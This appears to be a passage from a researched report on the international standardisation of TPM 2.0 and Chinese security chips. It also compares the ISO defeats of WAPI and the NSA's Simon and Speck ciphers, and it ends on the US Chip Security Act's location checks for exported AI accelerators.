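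The best-documented technical change was the addition of SM2 encryption and decryption, which the 2015 text lacked. The TCG added these functions in draft version 1.62, whose public review ended on 7 July 2020. It attributed the change to feedback during the ISO process for the 2015 edition and to a solution that members of the Greater China forum had proposed.

The TCG does not identify who sent the feedback. China's national body is the most likely source, but another country or a company's expert could have sent it. In either case, the request came from the ISO process, and companies in the consortium then designed the response. Both steps were needed under the PAS rules, because a national body cannot change the text and the forum cannot vote at ISO.

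It also took about five years, during which the international standard contained an incomplete version of SM2. China had voted for the standard despite this.

The request for SM2 encryption was easier to grant than Germany's request that TPMs arrive switched off. SM2 encryption was an optional addition, so a manufacturer with no Chinese customers could ignore it. Switching TPMs off by default would have affected every manufacturer and every program that relied on the chip. The TCG may have had other reasons for accepting one request and not the other, but a consortium of companies generally finds it easier to add an option than to give up a feature its members use.

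### What a yes vote commits a state to

A yes vote approves the publication of a document, but does not oblige any country to use it, adopt it as a national standard or admit products that follow it. In some countries, the government does not cast the vote. China's national body is a state agency, while those of Germany and the United States are private organisations. Germany's comments nevertheless relied heavily on federal policy.

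In 2015 China approved ISO/IEC 11889, an international standard for a chip that Chinese licensing rules still kept foreign companies from selling in China. China's later TCM standards do not list it among their references.

The United States went further, at least on paper, by adopting Part 1 as a national standard, according to a catalogue entry from the American standards body INCITS (2020). INCITS (2024) lists a reaffirmed edition with text identical to the international one. The American standard cites US federal documents on signatures and cryptographic modules, as well as Chinese documents on SM2 and SM4, which are algorithms from China's cryptography regulator. Its scope excludes any analysis of how good these algorithms are.

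The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their mandatory technical rules on relevant international standards, whether they voted for or against those standards. Members are exempt where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as national security, and this exception is easy to invoke for a security chip.

A vote also covers only one edition. The TCG kept publishing new versions of TPM 2.0 after 2015 without another ballot, and manufacturers could follow those instead. In May 2021 ISO and IEC confirmed the 2015 text unchanged, although the TCG had already drafted the functions for SM2 encryption.

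The vote still had some value, because a government that has approved the text will find it harder to argue later that the design itself is unacceptable, and a company can cite the result when it asks a customer or regulator to accept a TPM. The yes votes of 2015 are evidence that rival states could tolerate the same document, but much weaker evidence that they would trust or buy the same chip.

### The revision of 2026

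National bodies are now voting on TPM 2.0 again. The TCG had planned to begin a new submission in late 2020, but the revision did not reach national bodies until 2026. An ISO/IEC (2015) catalogue record shows that a regular review of Part 4 began on 15 April 2026, and ISO/IEC marked Part 2 for revision on 29 May. Part 1 of the third edition became a registered draft on 21 July, according to its ISO/IEC (2026) project record. A twelve-week ballot on Part 2 began on 22 September, according to that part's ISO/IEC (2026) record, and should close in mid-December.

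The new edition is China's first chance to bring SM2 encryption into the international standard. The draft probably includes it, because the TCG intended to base the draft on the 2020 version of its specification or a later one. It is less clear whether the draft also includes the post-quantum algorithms that the TCG added in March 2026, since the project records do not identify the TCG version used. If it omits them, the third edition will already be behind the TCG specification when it is published.

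Germany's complaint about loose conformity still applies. According to the ISO/IEC summaries, the new Part 1 again leaves assurance levels out of scope, and Part 3 allows for the fact that a fully compliant implementation is sometimes impossible. In those cases, anything a vendor supplies counts as compliant if it fits the general description of the function.

German experts are taking part in the new round. The entry for *ISO/IEC DIS 11889-1* (2026) shows that DIN opened a project on the revision on 29 May and assigned it to its committee for information security, cybersecurity and privacy. The TCG still maintains the text, so the experts' options are the same as in 2014. They can comment, and they can vote for or against the whole document.

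## Which security chips computers in China have used since the 2015 vote

China and the United States approved the same TPM specification in 2015, but their computers did not end up with the same chips. Lenovo does not support the built-in TPM on its servers in mainland China. Customers there can add a card with a different chip, which on several server models is a TPM 2.0 from the Chinese company Nationz.

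Most of the evidence comes from manufacturers' documents about servers. These show which chips customers could buy but not how many bought each kind, and there seems to be no public count of the foreign TPMs, Chinese TPMs and TCMs in Chinese computers.

### Lenovo's servers

Lenovo's server instructions are undated, so the years below are approximate launch years for the hardware. Lenovo may have revised the wording of the instructions after launch.

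| Server | Approximate launch | Security chips offered in mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| SD530 | 2017 | TCM |
| SR630, SR650 | 2017 | TCM or Nationz TPM |
| ST250 | 2018 | TCM or Nationz TPM |
| SR655 | 2019 | TCM or TPM |
| SN550 V2 | 2021 | TCM or "Lenovo-qualified" TPM |
| ST650 V2 | 2021 | TCM or TPM |
| SR630 V4, SR650 V4 | 2024–2025 | TPM 2.0 |

Lenovo's *Enable TPM/TCM* for the SD530 has the strictest wording. It rules out the TPM altogether for customers in China and offers them a TCM card. Lenovo's *Enable TCM/TPM* for the SR630 rules out only the "integrated" TPM and offers a card with either a TCM or a Nationz TPM. Lenovo's product guide for the SR650 lists the same two chips as options for China only and specifies that the Nationz chip is a TPM 2.0.

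These three servers date from the same year, so a change in Chinese policy between launches cannot explain the difference. Lenovo may have written the SD530 page before it approved the Nationz card, or it may never have offered the card for that model.

The instructions for the ST250 still name Nationz. Those for the SN550 V2 specify a TPM card that Lenovo has qualified, and those for the ST650 V2 mention only a "TPM adapter". This wording does not show that Lenovo had begun to offer foreign chips, because Lenovo's *TCM/TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)* also calls the SR630's card just a "TPM adapter", although the other page for that server names Nationz. Lenovo's *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)*, the equivalent page for the SR655, omits the TCM from its title but still lists it as an option in the text.

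The newest servers show a clearer change. Lenovo's *Enable TPM* pages for the SR630 V4 and SR650 V4 list a TPM 2.0 card and no longer mention the TCM. The international specification seems to have displaced the Chinese one on at least these models. Lenovo gives no reason, but demand for the TCM may have been low, or a TPM 2.0 with Chinese algorithms may have met the same need.

Lenovo still rules out the integrated TPM on these servers, although China's licensing rules no longer require a permit for an ordinary TPM. Procurement conditions, customers' preferences or caution could explain this.

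The 2015 vote may have made it easier for Lenovo to offer a Chinese TPM 2.0 chip, but it was not necessary, since Nationz could have built the chip from the TCG's own documents.

### Dell's China-specific TPM

Dell also sells separate TPMs for China, and one of them shows how a chip can follow the specification and still be of little use to a verifier. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article, last modified in August 2025, describes a problem on servers that run ESXi, VMware's software for hosting several virtual machines on one computer. ESXi can tie its encryption settings to the server's TPM, but the command to turn this on fails if the server has an early Nationz chip with the part number WFD8R.

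Dell traces the failure to a missing endorsement key certificate, which ESXi needs to trust an individual server. Better algorithm support would not supply the missing link between the key and its maker.

Dell, one of the world's largest server makers, suggests its standard TPM as a remedy, "if allowed by Chinese law". So ten years after the vote, Dell still left customers to find out whether they could lawfully use the chip in China.

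The fault was specific to one product. Dell reports that two later China-specific chips, made for its next generation of servers, support the ESXi function, though apparently not in the R6515 and R7515 models.

### Nationz and the NS350

Nationz, a Shenzhen company that now uses the English name NSING Technologies, is the only Chinese TPM maker that both Lenovo and Dell name. Its best-documented chip is the NS350, because Nationz applied for a French security certificate for it and had to publish a description of what the evaluators would examine.

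That description, by Liu and Jia (2024), in *Security Target for Trusted Platform Module 2.0 NS350 v30*, lists these algorithms:

- **Public-key cryptography:** RSA with keys of 2,048, 3,072 or 4,096 bits, and elliptic-curve methods on the American P-256 and P-384 curves
- **Symmetric encryption:** AES with keys of 128 or 256 bits
- **Hashing:** SHA-1, SHA-256 and SHA-384

A Chinese company has built a TPM entirely around the algorithms that the TCG's PC profile favours, without SM2, SM3 or SM4. Its random number generator also follows American standards. This makes sense for a chip the company wants to sell abroad, but in this configuration the chip would not meet China's own certification requirements.

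Nationz plans to make a TPM 2.0 chip with both Chinese and international algorithms for AI data centres, according to its draft Hong Kong listing document of March 2026. It may already sell other chips or firmware versions with Chinese algorithms, since it says its security products in general support SM2, SM3 and SM4. But the NS350's French certificate is not evidence of such a chip.

Liu and Jia also describe where the trust in the NS350 comes from. Each chip generates five endorsement keys internally, three for RSA and two for elliptic curves. The manufacturer, Nationz, controls the server that issues the certificates and holds the keys that sign them. Engineers in Shenzhen develop the chip, and a plant in Tainan, Taiwan, makes the silicon. Sites in Chungli, Taiwan, and Suzhou, China, test the chips and load the certificates. A German or American ministry that bought the NS350 would depend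 on Nationz just as a Chinese ministry would depend on Infineon if it bought Infineon's chips.

#### The French certificate

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certified the NS350 on 5 October 2024, according to its *NS350 v30 (TPM Firmware 30.30.9220.9488)* (2024). Nationz's Singapore subsidiary sponsored the evaluation, which a French laboratory run by Thales and the space agency CNES carried out. ANSSI (2025) issued a replacement certificate the following March, valid until October 2029.

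The certificate is at Common Criteria level EAL4+, the fourth of seven assurance levels with some additions. One addition, AVA_VAN.4, covers resistance to attackers of moderate ability. STMicroelectronics' Chinese-language product page for a competing chip, the ST33KTPM2X, lists a higher target, AVA_VAN.5, which covers resistance to highly capable attackers.

According to ANSSI's certification report (2024), some of the NS350's cryptography departed from the agency's guidelines, but the evaluators found no weakness that an attacker of the assumed strength could exploit. The agency adds that a certificate is not a recommendation and does not guarantee that the chip has no exploitable flaws.

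Recognition abroad is also uneven. A European agreement recognises certificates for chips of this kind at their full level, but the wider international arrangement, which includes the United States, recognises this certificate only at EAL2, two levels lower. Still, a Western government agency has endorsed the evaluation of a Chinese TPM, which goes further than voting for a standard.

#### Sales at home and abroad

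Nationz says its trusted computing chips have long held a leading position in China and are used in company computers, servers and industrial machines. Its listing document attributes the claim of a leading position to China Insights Consultancy but gives no market share with it. The revenue figures are little help in checking the claim. NSING Technologies' *2026年半年度报告* (2026) reports about 435 million yuan from integrated circuits and related components in the first half of 2026, but that total also covers controllers for appliances, robots and batteries.

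The NS350 has a European certificate and some Western software support. wolfSSL's *wolfTPM supports NSING Technologies NS350* announces that wolfTPM, an open-source package for embedded devices, supports the chip from version 3.6.0. wolfTPM already worked with an older Nationz chip, the Z32H330TC. Nationz also keeps separate brands for China and for foreign markets, and has built a supply chain in Taiwan and Malaysia to meet foreign buyers' requirements. All of this suggests that it wants to export, but none of these documents names a PC maker that puts a Nationz TPM in computers sold outside China.

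### Windows 11 in China

Microsoft released Windows 11 in October 2021 and made TPM 2.0 a minimum requirement. *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11*, Ye's article in the South China Morning Post, reported that many users in China could not upgrade because their computers had no TPM. One user on the social network Weibo wrote that Dell had removed the TPM from laptops sold in China to comply with government policy.

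Verdict's *Windows 11 broken in China due to security chip requirement* describes many complaints on Weibo, with screenshots of an error message. Neither article gives the number of affected computers. The two are not fully independent, because Verdict took its analysts' comments from the South China Morning Post.

The complaints were probably real, but the TPM may not have caused all of them. Verdict quotes a message that the computer does not meet the minimum requirements, with no mention of which one it failed. Windows 11 also requires a fairly recent processor, among other things, so an old laptop could fail for a different reason. Some owners may also have had a TPM in their processor's firmware that the manufacturer had switched off. This was a common problem elsewhere too. Verdict cites a survey of 30 million Windows devices worldwide by the software company Lansweeper, in which nearly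 half had no TPM enabled.

Under Microsoft's existing hardware requirements, quoted by Digital Trends, some systems are "not required to ship with a TPM support enabled" if Microsoft approves. The exemption covers special-purpose commercial systems, custom orders and customer systems with a custom version of the software.

The quoted passage does not mention China, but William Li, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told the South China Morning Post that these versions were for countries that do not allow the original encryption technology, "namely China and Russia". TechRadar's *Microsoft's plan for Windows 11 dominance still has a big TPM problem* also reports that Microsoft found a way round the requirement for business customers in China.

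The exemption would suit a ministry or bank that orders thousands of identical computers. It would not help someone who wanted to upgrade a laptop bought in a shop, because the manufacturer has to obtain approval before the computer ships.

Microsoft relaxed its rule for some buyers rather than accept the TCM as a substitute. This was simpler because TCMs built to the 2012 standards could not have processed the commands Windows sends.

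### Linux and the libtpms emulator

A chip with Chinese algorithms is useful only if the computer's software can use them. The Linux kernel's TPM code had a name for SM3 by October 2021, when Tianjia Zhang, a developer at Alibaba, proposed shortening it from "SM3_256" to "SM3". In the discussion of Zhang (2021), in *[PATCH 0/2] tpm*, Ken Goldman replied that the TCG's working group had considered the name in February 2020. Someone there had raised the possibility of a 512-bit version, which would make the longer name useful. Goldman expected the TCG to keep the longer name because many specifications and programs already used it.

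The exchange shows that a Chinese company was working on this part of Linux and that SM3 was established in the code, but not how many Linux computers use SM3 to record their measurements.

Support for SM3 and SM4 came later in libtpms, a software library that emulates a TPM, usually for a virtual machine. *tpm2 add SM3 and SM4 support* (fly2x, 2023) is a patch, submitted in November 2023, that adds both algorithms. Before then, building libtpms with SM3 turned on would have produced an error message that SM3 was not supported.

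Eight years after the vote, libtpms, a widely used implementation of TPM 2.0, contained code for the Chinese encryption algorithm SM4 that did not work. The patch had to add a missing semicolon after one block of existing SM4 test data and correct the name of another block. Without the semicolon, the code could not have compiled with SM4 turned on, so it is likely that nobody had used SM4 in that version of libtpms.

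The patch leaves both algorithms off unless the person building the library enables them. It is part of a package on a Chinese build server, and other Linux distributions may not have adopted it. Because the patch doesn't add support for SM2, a virtual machine with this version could keep an SM3 bank and encrypt its stored keys with SM4, but could not sign a quote with SM2. The Shanghai server in the earlier example, which accepts only SM3 and SM2, would have to reject its reports.

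### Certificates across the border

Foreign companies have been able to apply for Chinese certification since 2020, but none of the manufacturers' documents shows that a foreign company has obtained it for a TPM. STMicroelectronics' Chinese-language page lists Common Criteria, TCG and American FIPS certification, but no Chinese certificate. A company that had one would have good reason to advertise it to Chinese customers, though its absence from a product page is weak evidence that the company doesn't have one.

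Western software does not necessarily exclude Chinese chips. Microsoft's *TPM Key Attestation* explains how a company's own certificate authority can check that a key is inside a TPM. The administrator can add TPM manufacturers' certificates to a list of trusted ones, and can therefore accept Nationz's chips by adding Nationz's certificates. The administrator can also list each computer's public endorsement key. This needs no manufacturer's certificate, so it could in principle work even for a chip like Dell's WFD8R, but the administrator then has to establish in some other way that the chip is genuine.

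Microsoft also publishes a collection of manufacturers' certificates for its Host Guardian Service, which checks servers before they may run protected virtual machines. Microsoft's *Install trusted TPM root certificates* tells administrators to contact the chip or server maker if a certificate is missing. It is unclear whether the collection includes Nationz's certificates. If it does not, buyers of Nationz chips must take this extra step, and many administrators will probably trust only the certificates in the collection.

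SM2 faces a stricter limit, because Microsoft states that its key attestation works only for RSA keys. The NS350 could support attestation with its RSA keys, but a chip that offered only the Chinese algorithms could not, even if the administrator trusted its maker.

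## National designs that ISO members voted down

TPM 2.0 passed its ballot in 2015, but ISO and IEC members have turned down security designs from both China and the United States. In 2006 they rejected WAPI, China's security scheme for wireless networks. In 2018 they ended a project to standardise Simon and Speck, two ciphers from the US National Security Agency (NSA). WAPI would have replaced part of a standard already used worldwide, while Simon and Speck would only have been added to a list of ciphers. In both cases the designers held back information that other countries wanted.

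### China's wireless mandate

Early Wi-Fi networks used an encryption method called WEP, which proved easy to break. The IEEE, the engineers' organisation that writes the Wi-Fi specification (802.11), developed a stronger scheme called 802.11i. A Chinese group with government backing developed WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), in which a central server checks both the user's device and the access point before the two communicate.

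*Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004), a presentation by an American industry association, reports that China issued two wireless security standards in May 2003 and planned to make them compulsory that December. The standards relied on the cipher SMS4, later renamed SM4, whose design China disclosed to only eleven Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers had to find a partner among the eleven (Ellinger, 2006) because they could not build the cipher from a public document, as TPM makers could later do.

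Intel and other foreign companies objected, and the mandate became a trade dispute between the United States and China. China suspended it in 2004 after American officials met Vice-Premier Wu Yi. *China Walks Out of Encryption Meeting*, a news report from June 2006, says that the United States had advised China to take WAPI to ISO instead.

ISO approval would have brought China prestige and made a WAPI mandate harder for other countries to challenge under World Trade Organization rules, because the mandate would have been based on an international standard. The threat of a formal challenge was perhaps smaller than it sounds. *Shaking Grounds?*, a working paper on Chinese standards by Breznitz and Murphree, found that only one dispute over standards, about the word "sardines", had ever gone to arbitration.

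### Two incompatible amendments

National bodies voted on WAPI and 802.11i at the same time, from October 2005 to March 2006. Both were amendments to ISO/IEC 8802-11, the international edition of the Wi-Fi specification. The fast-track rules, printed in the WAPI draft (ISO/IEC, 2005), set the same 75% threshold as the PAS procedure and also required support from two-thirds of JTC 1's participating members that voted.

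A country could vote for both amendments, but the two could not be combined because they changed the same passages in contradictory ways. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *Fast Track Executive Summary Letter* (2006) explained this and urged national bodies to approve at most one.

WAPI also deleted WEP from the standard. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *Proposed general comments for NB's on ISO/IEC JTC1 Fast Track ballot* (2006) warned that more than 200 million existing devices would immediately stop conforming, and that many could not be upgraded to either new scheme. China replied that keeping WEP would compromise security and hurt ISO's prestige. 802.11i discouraged WEP but kept it in the standard, and gave old devices an interim upgrade. China was right that WEP was weak, but any country could have banned it at home without removing it from the international text.

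The WAPI draft made no cipher mandatory. It left the choice to national or regional regulations and mentioned China's own algorithm, SMS4, only in a non-binding annex. This resembles TPM 2.0's approach, but TPM 2.0 also has a PC profile that gives conforming chips some published algorithms in common. WAPI had no such minimum, so two conforming devices from different countries might have been unable to communicate, and most manufacturers could not have built the Chinese version. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group suggested that China either publish SMS4 and make it mandatory or make another cipher mandatory, with time for outside review in both cases.

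China declassified SMS4 in January 2006, about two months before the ballot closed. That was too late for foreign cryptographers to examine it properly. In June a contributor to a cryptography mailing list wrote in *Chinese WAPI protocol?* that the cipher seemed to have had little if any expert scrutiny, and certainly nothing like that given to AES, which 802.11i used.

The IEEE group also objected that WAPI defined its own certificate format and authentication method, which the group thought other committees should review. China answered that the new certificate format was optional and that devices had to support the usual one, X.509. The proposal had also changed substantially as late as August 2005, and the group knew of no product on the market that used the latest version. Companies outside China had tried for two years to buy a WAPI device and failed.

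The IEEE group was campaigning for its own design, so its claims about WAPI's quality may be biased. But anyone with the draft could check that it deleted WEP and required no published cipher, both serious faults in an international standard.

### The result and China's complaint

WAPI received 22% support and 802.11i 86%, according to ballot documents described by InformationWeek. CERNET, China's academic network, reported eight votes for WAPI and 24 for 802.11i. The two reports are consistent if about 36 countries voted for or against WAPI and 28 for or against 802.11i. The totals can differ because abstentions do not count. On those figures, WAPI would have needed 27 votes to pass.

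In their comments, some members complained about WAPI's closed development process, its undisclosed algorithms and its incompatibility with existing equipment. Many also wanted the two designs harmonised. New Zealand's standards body thought parts of WAPI could be valuable additions later.

The Chinese group behind WAPI called the result unacceptable. It claimed to have 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had misled voters and blamed Intel for the defeat, as reported in InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. Some ISO members mentioned intense lobbying, which may have cost WAPI some votes, but lobbying would have had to account for nearly twenty votes to change the outcome. Chinese delegates walked out of a follow-up meeting that June, and the ISO/IEC catalogue shows the project was deleted in April 2007.

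### WAPI as an alternative

China then asked for much less. *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008), from the China National Body, proposed a separate WAPI standard that would leave 802.11i in place. It argued that ISO and IEC often publish alternative solutions to the same problem. It also said that China would not adopt 802.11i as a national standard because of "security loopholes and structural weaknesses".

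The IEEE objected to this plan, arguing that its engineers would go on developing Wi-Fi and WAPI would become an "orphan" that nobody kept compatible with the new versions. It also claimed that only its group had the experience to revise the standard, and that WAPI borrowed text under IEEE copyright. China replied that the two organisations could exchange information about planned changes, and that referring to an ISO/IEC standard infringed no copyright.

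In October 2009 China formally proposed WAPI as an "alternative security mechanism", as quoted by IEEE 802, the committee that oversees the Wi-Fi group. A later draft let users choose between AES and SMS4. SMS4 was a published cipher, AES was a Western alternative to it, and the proposal did not call for deleting anything. Even so, Kraemer (2011) recorded in *ISO & 802 Security* that people were still arguing about whether WAPI was a replacement or an addition. China withdrew the proposal, and the project ended in November 2011.

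Members never held a final ballot on this version, so it is uncertain whether they would have accepted it. Manufacturers would still have had to build and maintain a second way of authenticating devices as well as a second cipher, whereas adding SM3 and SM4 to a TPM leaves most of the chip's commands unchanged.

WAPI survived in China, where 22 organisations, including Lenovo, Huawei and the big telecom operators, formed an industry alliance to promote it soon after the 2006 defeat. China's national body reported in 2008 that WAPI had been used at the Beijing Olympics and was spreading fast. *The Rise of China in Technology Standards* (Breznitz and Murphree, 2013), a report based on more than sixty interviews, however, lists WAPI among several Chinese standards that had found no significant market abroad and mostly limited success at home. But Breznitz and Murphree also found that such standards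 helped Chinese manufacturers, because a possible rival technology pushed foreign patent holders to lower their royalties.

The dispute over Wi-Fi security continued after ISO members voted down the proposal. In 2017 China's national body was still raising concerns in ballots on IEEE standards, and IEEE 802 (2017) was still replying that it knew of no specific defect and asking for technical details of any attack. Stanley (2022) sent China another set of replies five years later in *IEEE 802/802.11 Working Group Response*.

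### The Dual_EC affair

The American ciphers faced distrust because of an earlier NSA design, Dual_EC, a random number generator that ISO adopted in November 2005. Its specification was public but did not reveal whether its designers could predict its output.

The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. Multiplying a point by a number gives another point, and x() stands for that point's horizontal coordinate. At each step the generator computes

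`output = x(sQ)`, with 16 bits removed

`next s = x(sP)`

Suppose the person who chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. From the output, that person can recover sQ after trying about 65,000 values for the missing bits, and then compute

`d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP`

This gives the next secret number and so all later output. Anyone else would have to work out d from P and Q, which is as hard as breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell from the specification whether someone held d, and needed to know how the designers had chosen P and Q.

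Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 pointed to a deliberate back door, and standards bodies withdrew Dual_EC.

### Simon and Speck

The NSA published Simon and Speck in 2013, the year of the Snowden leaks. Both are lightweight block ciphers, meant for devices with little computing power. Simon is better suited to hardware and Speck to software, and each comes in ten versions with different block and key sizes. In October 2014 the United States proposed adding them to ISO/IEC 29192-2, which already contained the lightweight ciphers PRESENT and CLEFIA. The addition would not have required anyone to use Simon or Speck, or to stop using PRESENT or CLEFIA.

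In *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, Ashur and Luykx point to the same trade advantage that ISO approval would have given WAPI. The NSA told Reuters that it wanted companies selling to the US government to use Simon and Speck, and that a global standard would make this more likely.

Ashur and Luykx were experts in the working group and opposed the ciphers, so their account gives only one side. They say they reconstructed one discussion of Dual_EC from memory because the official summary left it out. The ballot figures and the group's written reasons for cancelling the project are better evidence than Ashur and Luykx's impressions of how the NSA's staff behaved.

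#### The missing design reasons

Cipher designers normally explain their choices and describe the attacks they have tried. ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards*, a critical article from 2017, called this "mandatory best practice". The NSA had published complete descriptions of both ciphers but no such explanation. At the October 2015 meeting, one designer argued that this was not the designers' job.

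The NSA released a design document in 2017, after several countries had cited the lack of one as a reason to vote no. Much of its security section summarised other people's research. A round is one repetition of a cipher's scrambling step, and a cipher's security margin is the share of its rounds that known attacks cannot reach. The document claimed that this margin averaged around 30% and was never below 25%.

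The experts checked the claim with the document's own figures. The smallest version of Simon has 32 rounds. According to the NSA, the best single statistical pattern became useless at 12 rounds, and combining patterns might extend an attack by half, to 18. An attacker can usually add one round at each end, which makes 20 and leaves 12 of 32 rounds, or 37.5%. But the same calculation gave less than 30% for every other version of Simon, including one at 12.5%, and at most 18.2% for any version of Speck. The NSA then reduced its estimate for combined patterns from 50% to 25%, saying the first figure had been "very conservative".

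None of this broke either cipher. An NSA official called them good ciphers with solid security, and academics had studied them for years. Their simplicity is also a reason to doubt that they hid anything like the trapdoor in Dual_EC. Ashur and Luykx quote a question about whether a back door would go "in the AND or the XOR", two of the basic operations in Simon.

A more plausible danger was that the NSA had discovered an attack and kept it secret. Experts asked whether the agency had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of others. Its representatives declined to answer. An intelligence agency has obvious reasons to keep such knowledge secret, but the refusal left other countries unable to rule out the danger.

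#### Who objected, and how they voted

Some of the opposition came from American allies. Germany and Norway objected in the first consultation, while Russia supported the United States. *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017) reported that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel suspected that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it could break them.

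By 2017, the NSA had dropped all versions with blocks shorter than 128 bits. This addressed a separate worry that short blocks are unsafe when a device encrypts a lot of data. But the agency had used those versions to advertise the ciphers' efficiency, so dropping them weakened the case for adding the ciphers to a lightweight standard.

A draft at this stage needed consensus among national bodies, defined as no sustained opposition on substantial issues. If consensus was in doubt, a two-thirds majority could be enough.

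| Ballot on the draft | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, ending February 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Second, 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Third, ending February 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

In every ballot, most of the countries that took a side supported the ciphers. Support reached two-thirds in the second ballot, but the working group judged that serious opposition remained and asked for another draft. In the third, support would have been exactly two-thirds if one fewer country had voted against.

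At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, the group asked each country present whether to cancel the project or write a fourth draft. Eight voted to cancel, four voted to continue, and four abstained. SC 27, the parent committee, confirmed the decision. The group said that members did not sufficiently understand the ciphers' security, that the designers had refused requests for more information, and that the decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' quality.

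The margins were narrow partly because many countries lack the specialists to assess a cipher. In the first ballot, 26 countries abstained, and Ashur and Luykx say that others approve proposals by default. The burden of proof fell on objectors, who had to contact countries one by one and persuade them to look more closely.

The same working group was responsible for the standards that admitted SM3 and SM2 in 2018, so a connection with a government cryptography agency did not in itself disqualify a design. Ashur, who represented Belgium, said the Russians and Chinese were much more cooperative than the NSA in addressing concerns. This is one opponent's view, but it fits the group's written reasons, which include the refusal to explain but not the ciphers' nationality.

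### Radio tags

In November 2018, seven months after the Wuhan meeting, ISO and IEC still published two standards for using Simon and Speck in radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, small chips that let a scanner identify goods at a distance. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* presents them as especially important to an industry alliance that promotes such tags.

These standards came from another subcommittee, SC 31, which deals with automatic identification and was not bound by SC 27's refusal. A state that objects to a cipher therefore has to watch every committee that might adopt it. The ISO/IEC catalogue describes the Simon standard as a "crypto suite" that other documents can refer to, and lists it as confirmed in April 2024. The NSA got an international standard for one kind of device, though not a general recommendation from the cryptography experts.

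### Chinese ciphers in TLS

The internet's standards process allows an algorithm to be listed without being approved. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most connections to websites. RFC 8998 (Yang, 2021) describes how to use SM2, SM3 and SM4 with TLS 1.3, and states in its opening that the IETF does not endorse this use.

Yang published through the "independent submission" route, which requires no IETF consensus. The editor of the RFC series can accept such a document without commenting on its value. IANA, which keeps the internet's lists of technical numbers, then assigned numbers to the Chinese options: two for combinations of SM4 and SM3, one for SM2 signatures and one for the SM2 curve. Each is listed with a "No" in the "Recommended" column.

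When a browser connects, it sends the server the numbers of the options it supports. If the server also supports the Chinese ones, it may choose them. Otherwise it picks another option from the browser's list or ends the connection. Under Yang's rules, choosing the Chinese options also requires an SM2 certificate that the issuing authority has signed with SM2 and SM3. The rest of the TLS procedure stays the same, including how the two sides derive their keys. SM2 has its own key exchange method, but the guide forbids using it here.

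A number in the TCG's algorithm registry also implies no endorsement, though the registry has no column that marks an algorithm as not recommended. Yang's route needed less agreement than an ISO ballot because no group of countries had to approve the result. But the Chinese options gained only a public description and numbers that no other algorithm will use. Browser makers outside China can ignore these options, and their browsers will then be unable to reach a Chinese website that accepts nothing else.

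## The dispute over tracking functions in AI chips

If the US Congress requires exported AI accelerators to have a function that reveals their location, foreign buyers would have less choice about it than a browser maker that distrusts SM4, which can leave SM4 out of its product. In early December 2026 a bill to require location checks was close to becoming law. China's internet regulator had objected to such functions sixteen months earlier, when it summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI accelerators, over alleged backdoors in a chip designed for the Chinese market.

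### The Chip Security Act

American export controls limit which accelerators companies may sell to China, but a buyer in a third country can resell restricted chips to China. In *The Chip Security Act* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation supported the bill of that name, citing growing evidence that advanced American AI chips were reaching China, Russia, Iran and North Korea illegally, and stressing the military and hacking uses of AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, is poorly equipped to track the chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe its budget as small and its technology as outdated, and therefore favour methods that private companies can carry out.

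Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the US Congress in May 2025. The bill gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require "location verification" for covered chips before anyone exported or re-exported them, or transferred them within a foreign country. The technique had to be feasible on the day of enactment, so the bill did not require circuits that were yet to be designed. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reported that Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said the technical tools already existed.

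The requirement seems to have loosened since then. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed substitute from that July, extended the deadline to one year. It also replaced "outfitted with" with "secured by", which probably leaves room for methods outside the chip. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill as drafted in November 2026 allowed facility inspections, company assurances, or a chip's reply to a "ping", a short message that requests an immediate answer. Only the ping needs a function in the accelerator, so exporters could comply without one if the final law leaves the choice to them.

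The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, another defence of the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The clause keeps the Commerce Department from using this law to demand a kill switch, but it does not stop a manufacturer from adding one.

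American opponents objected on grounds of security and feasibility. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argued that location functions would create new vulnerabilities in the systems the chips power, including those of allied countries. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to journalists' requests to confirm his account.

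The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Support for tighter controls grew in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes reports that US intelligence officials believed that a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive. China's Foreign Ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

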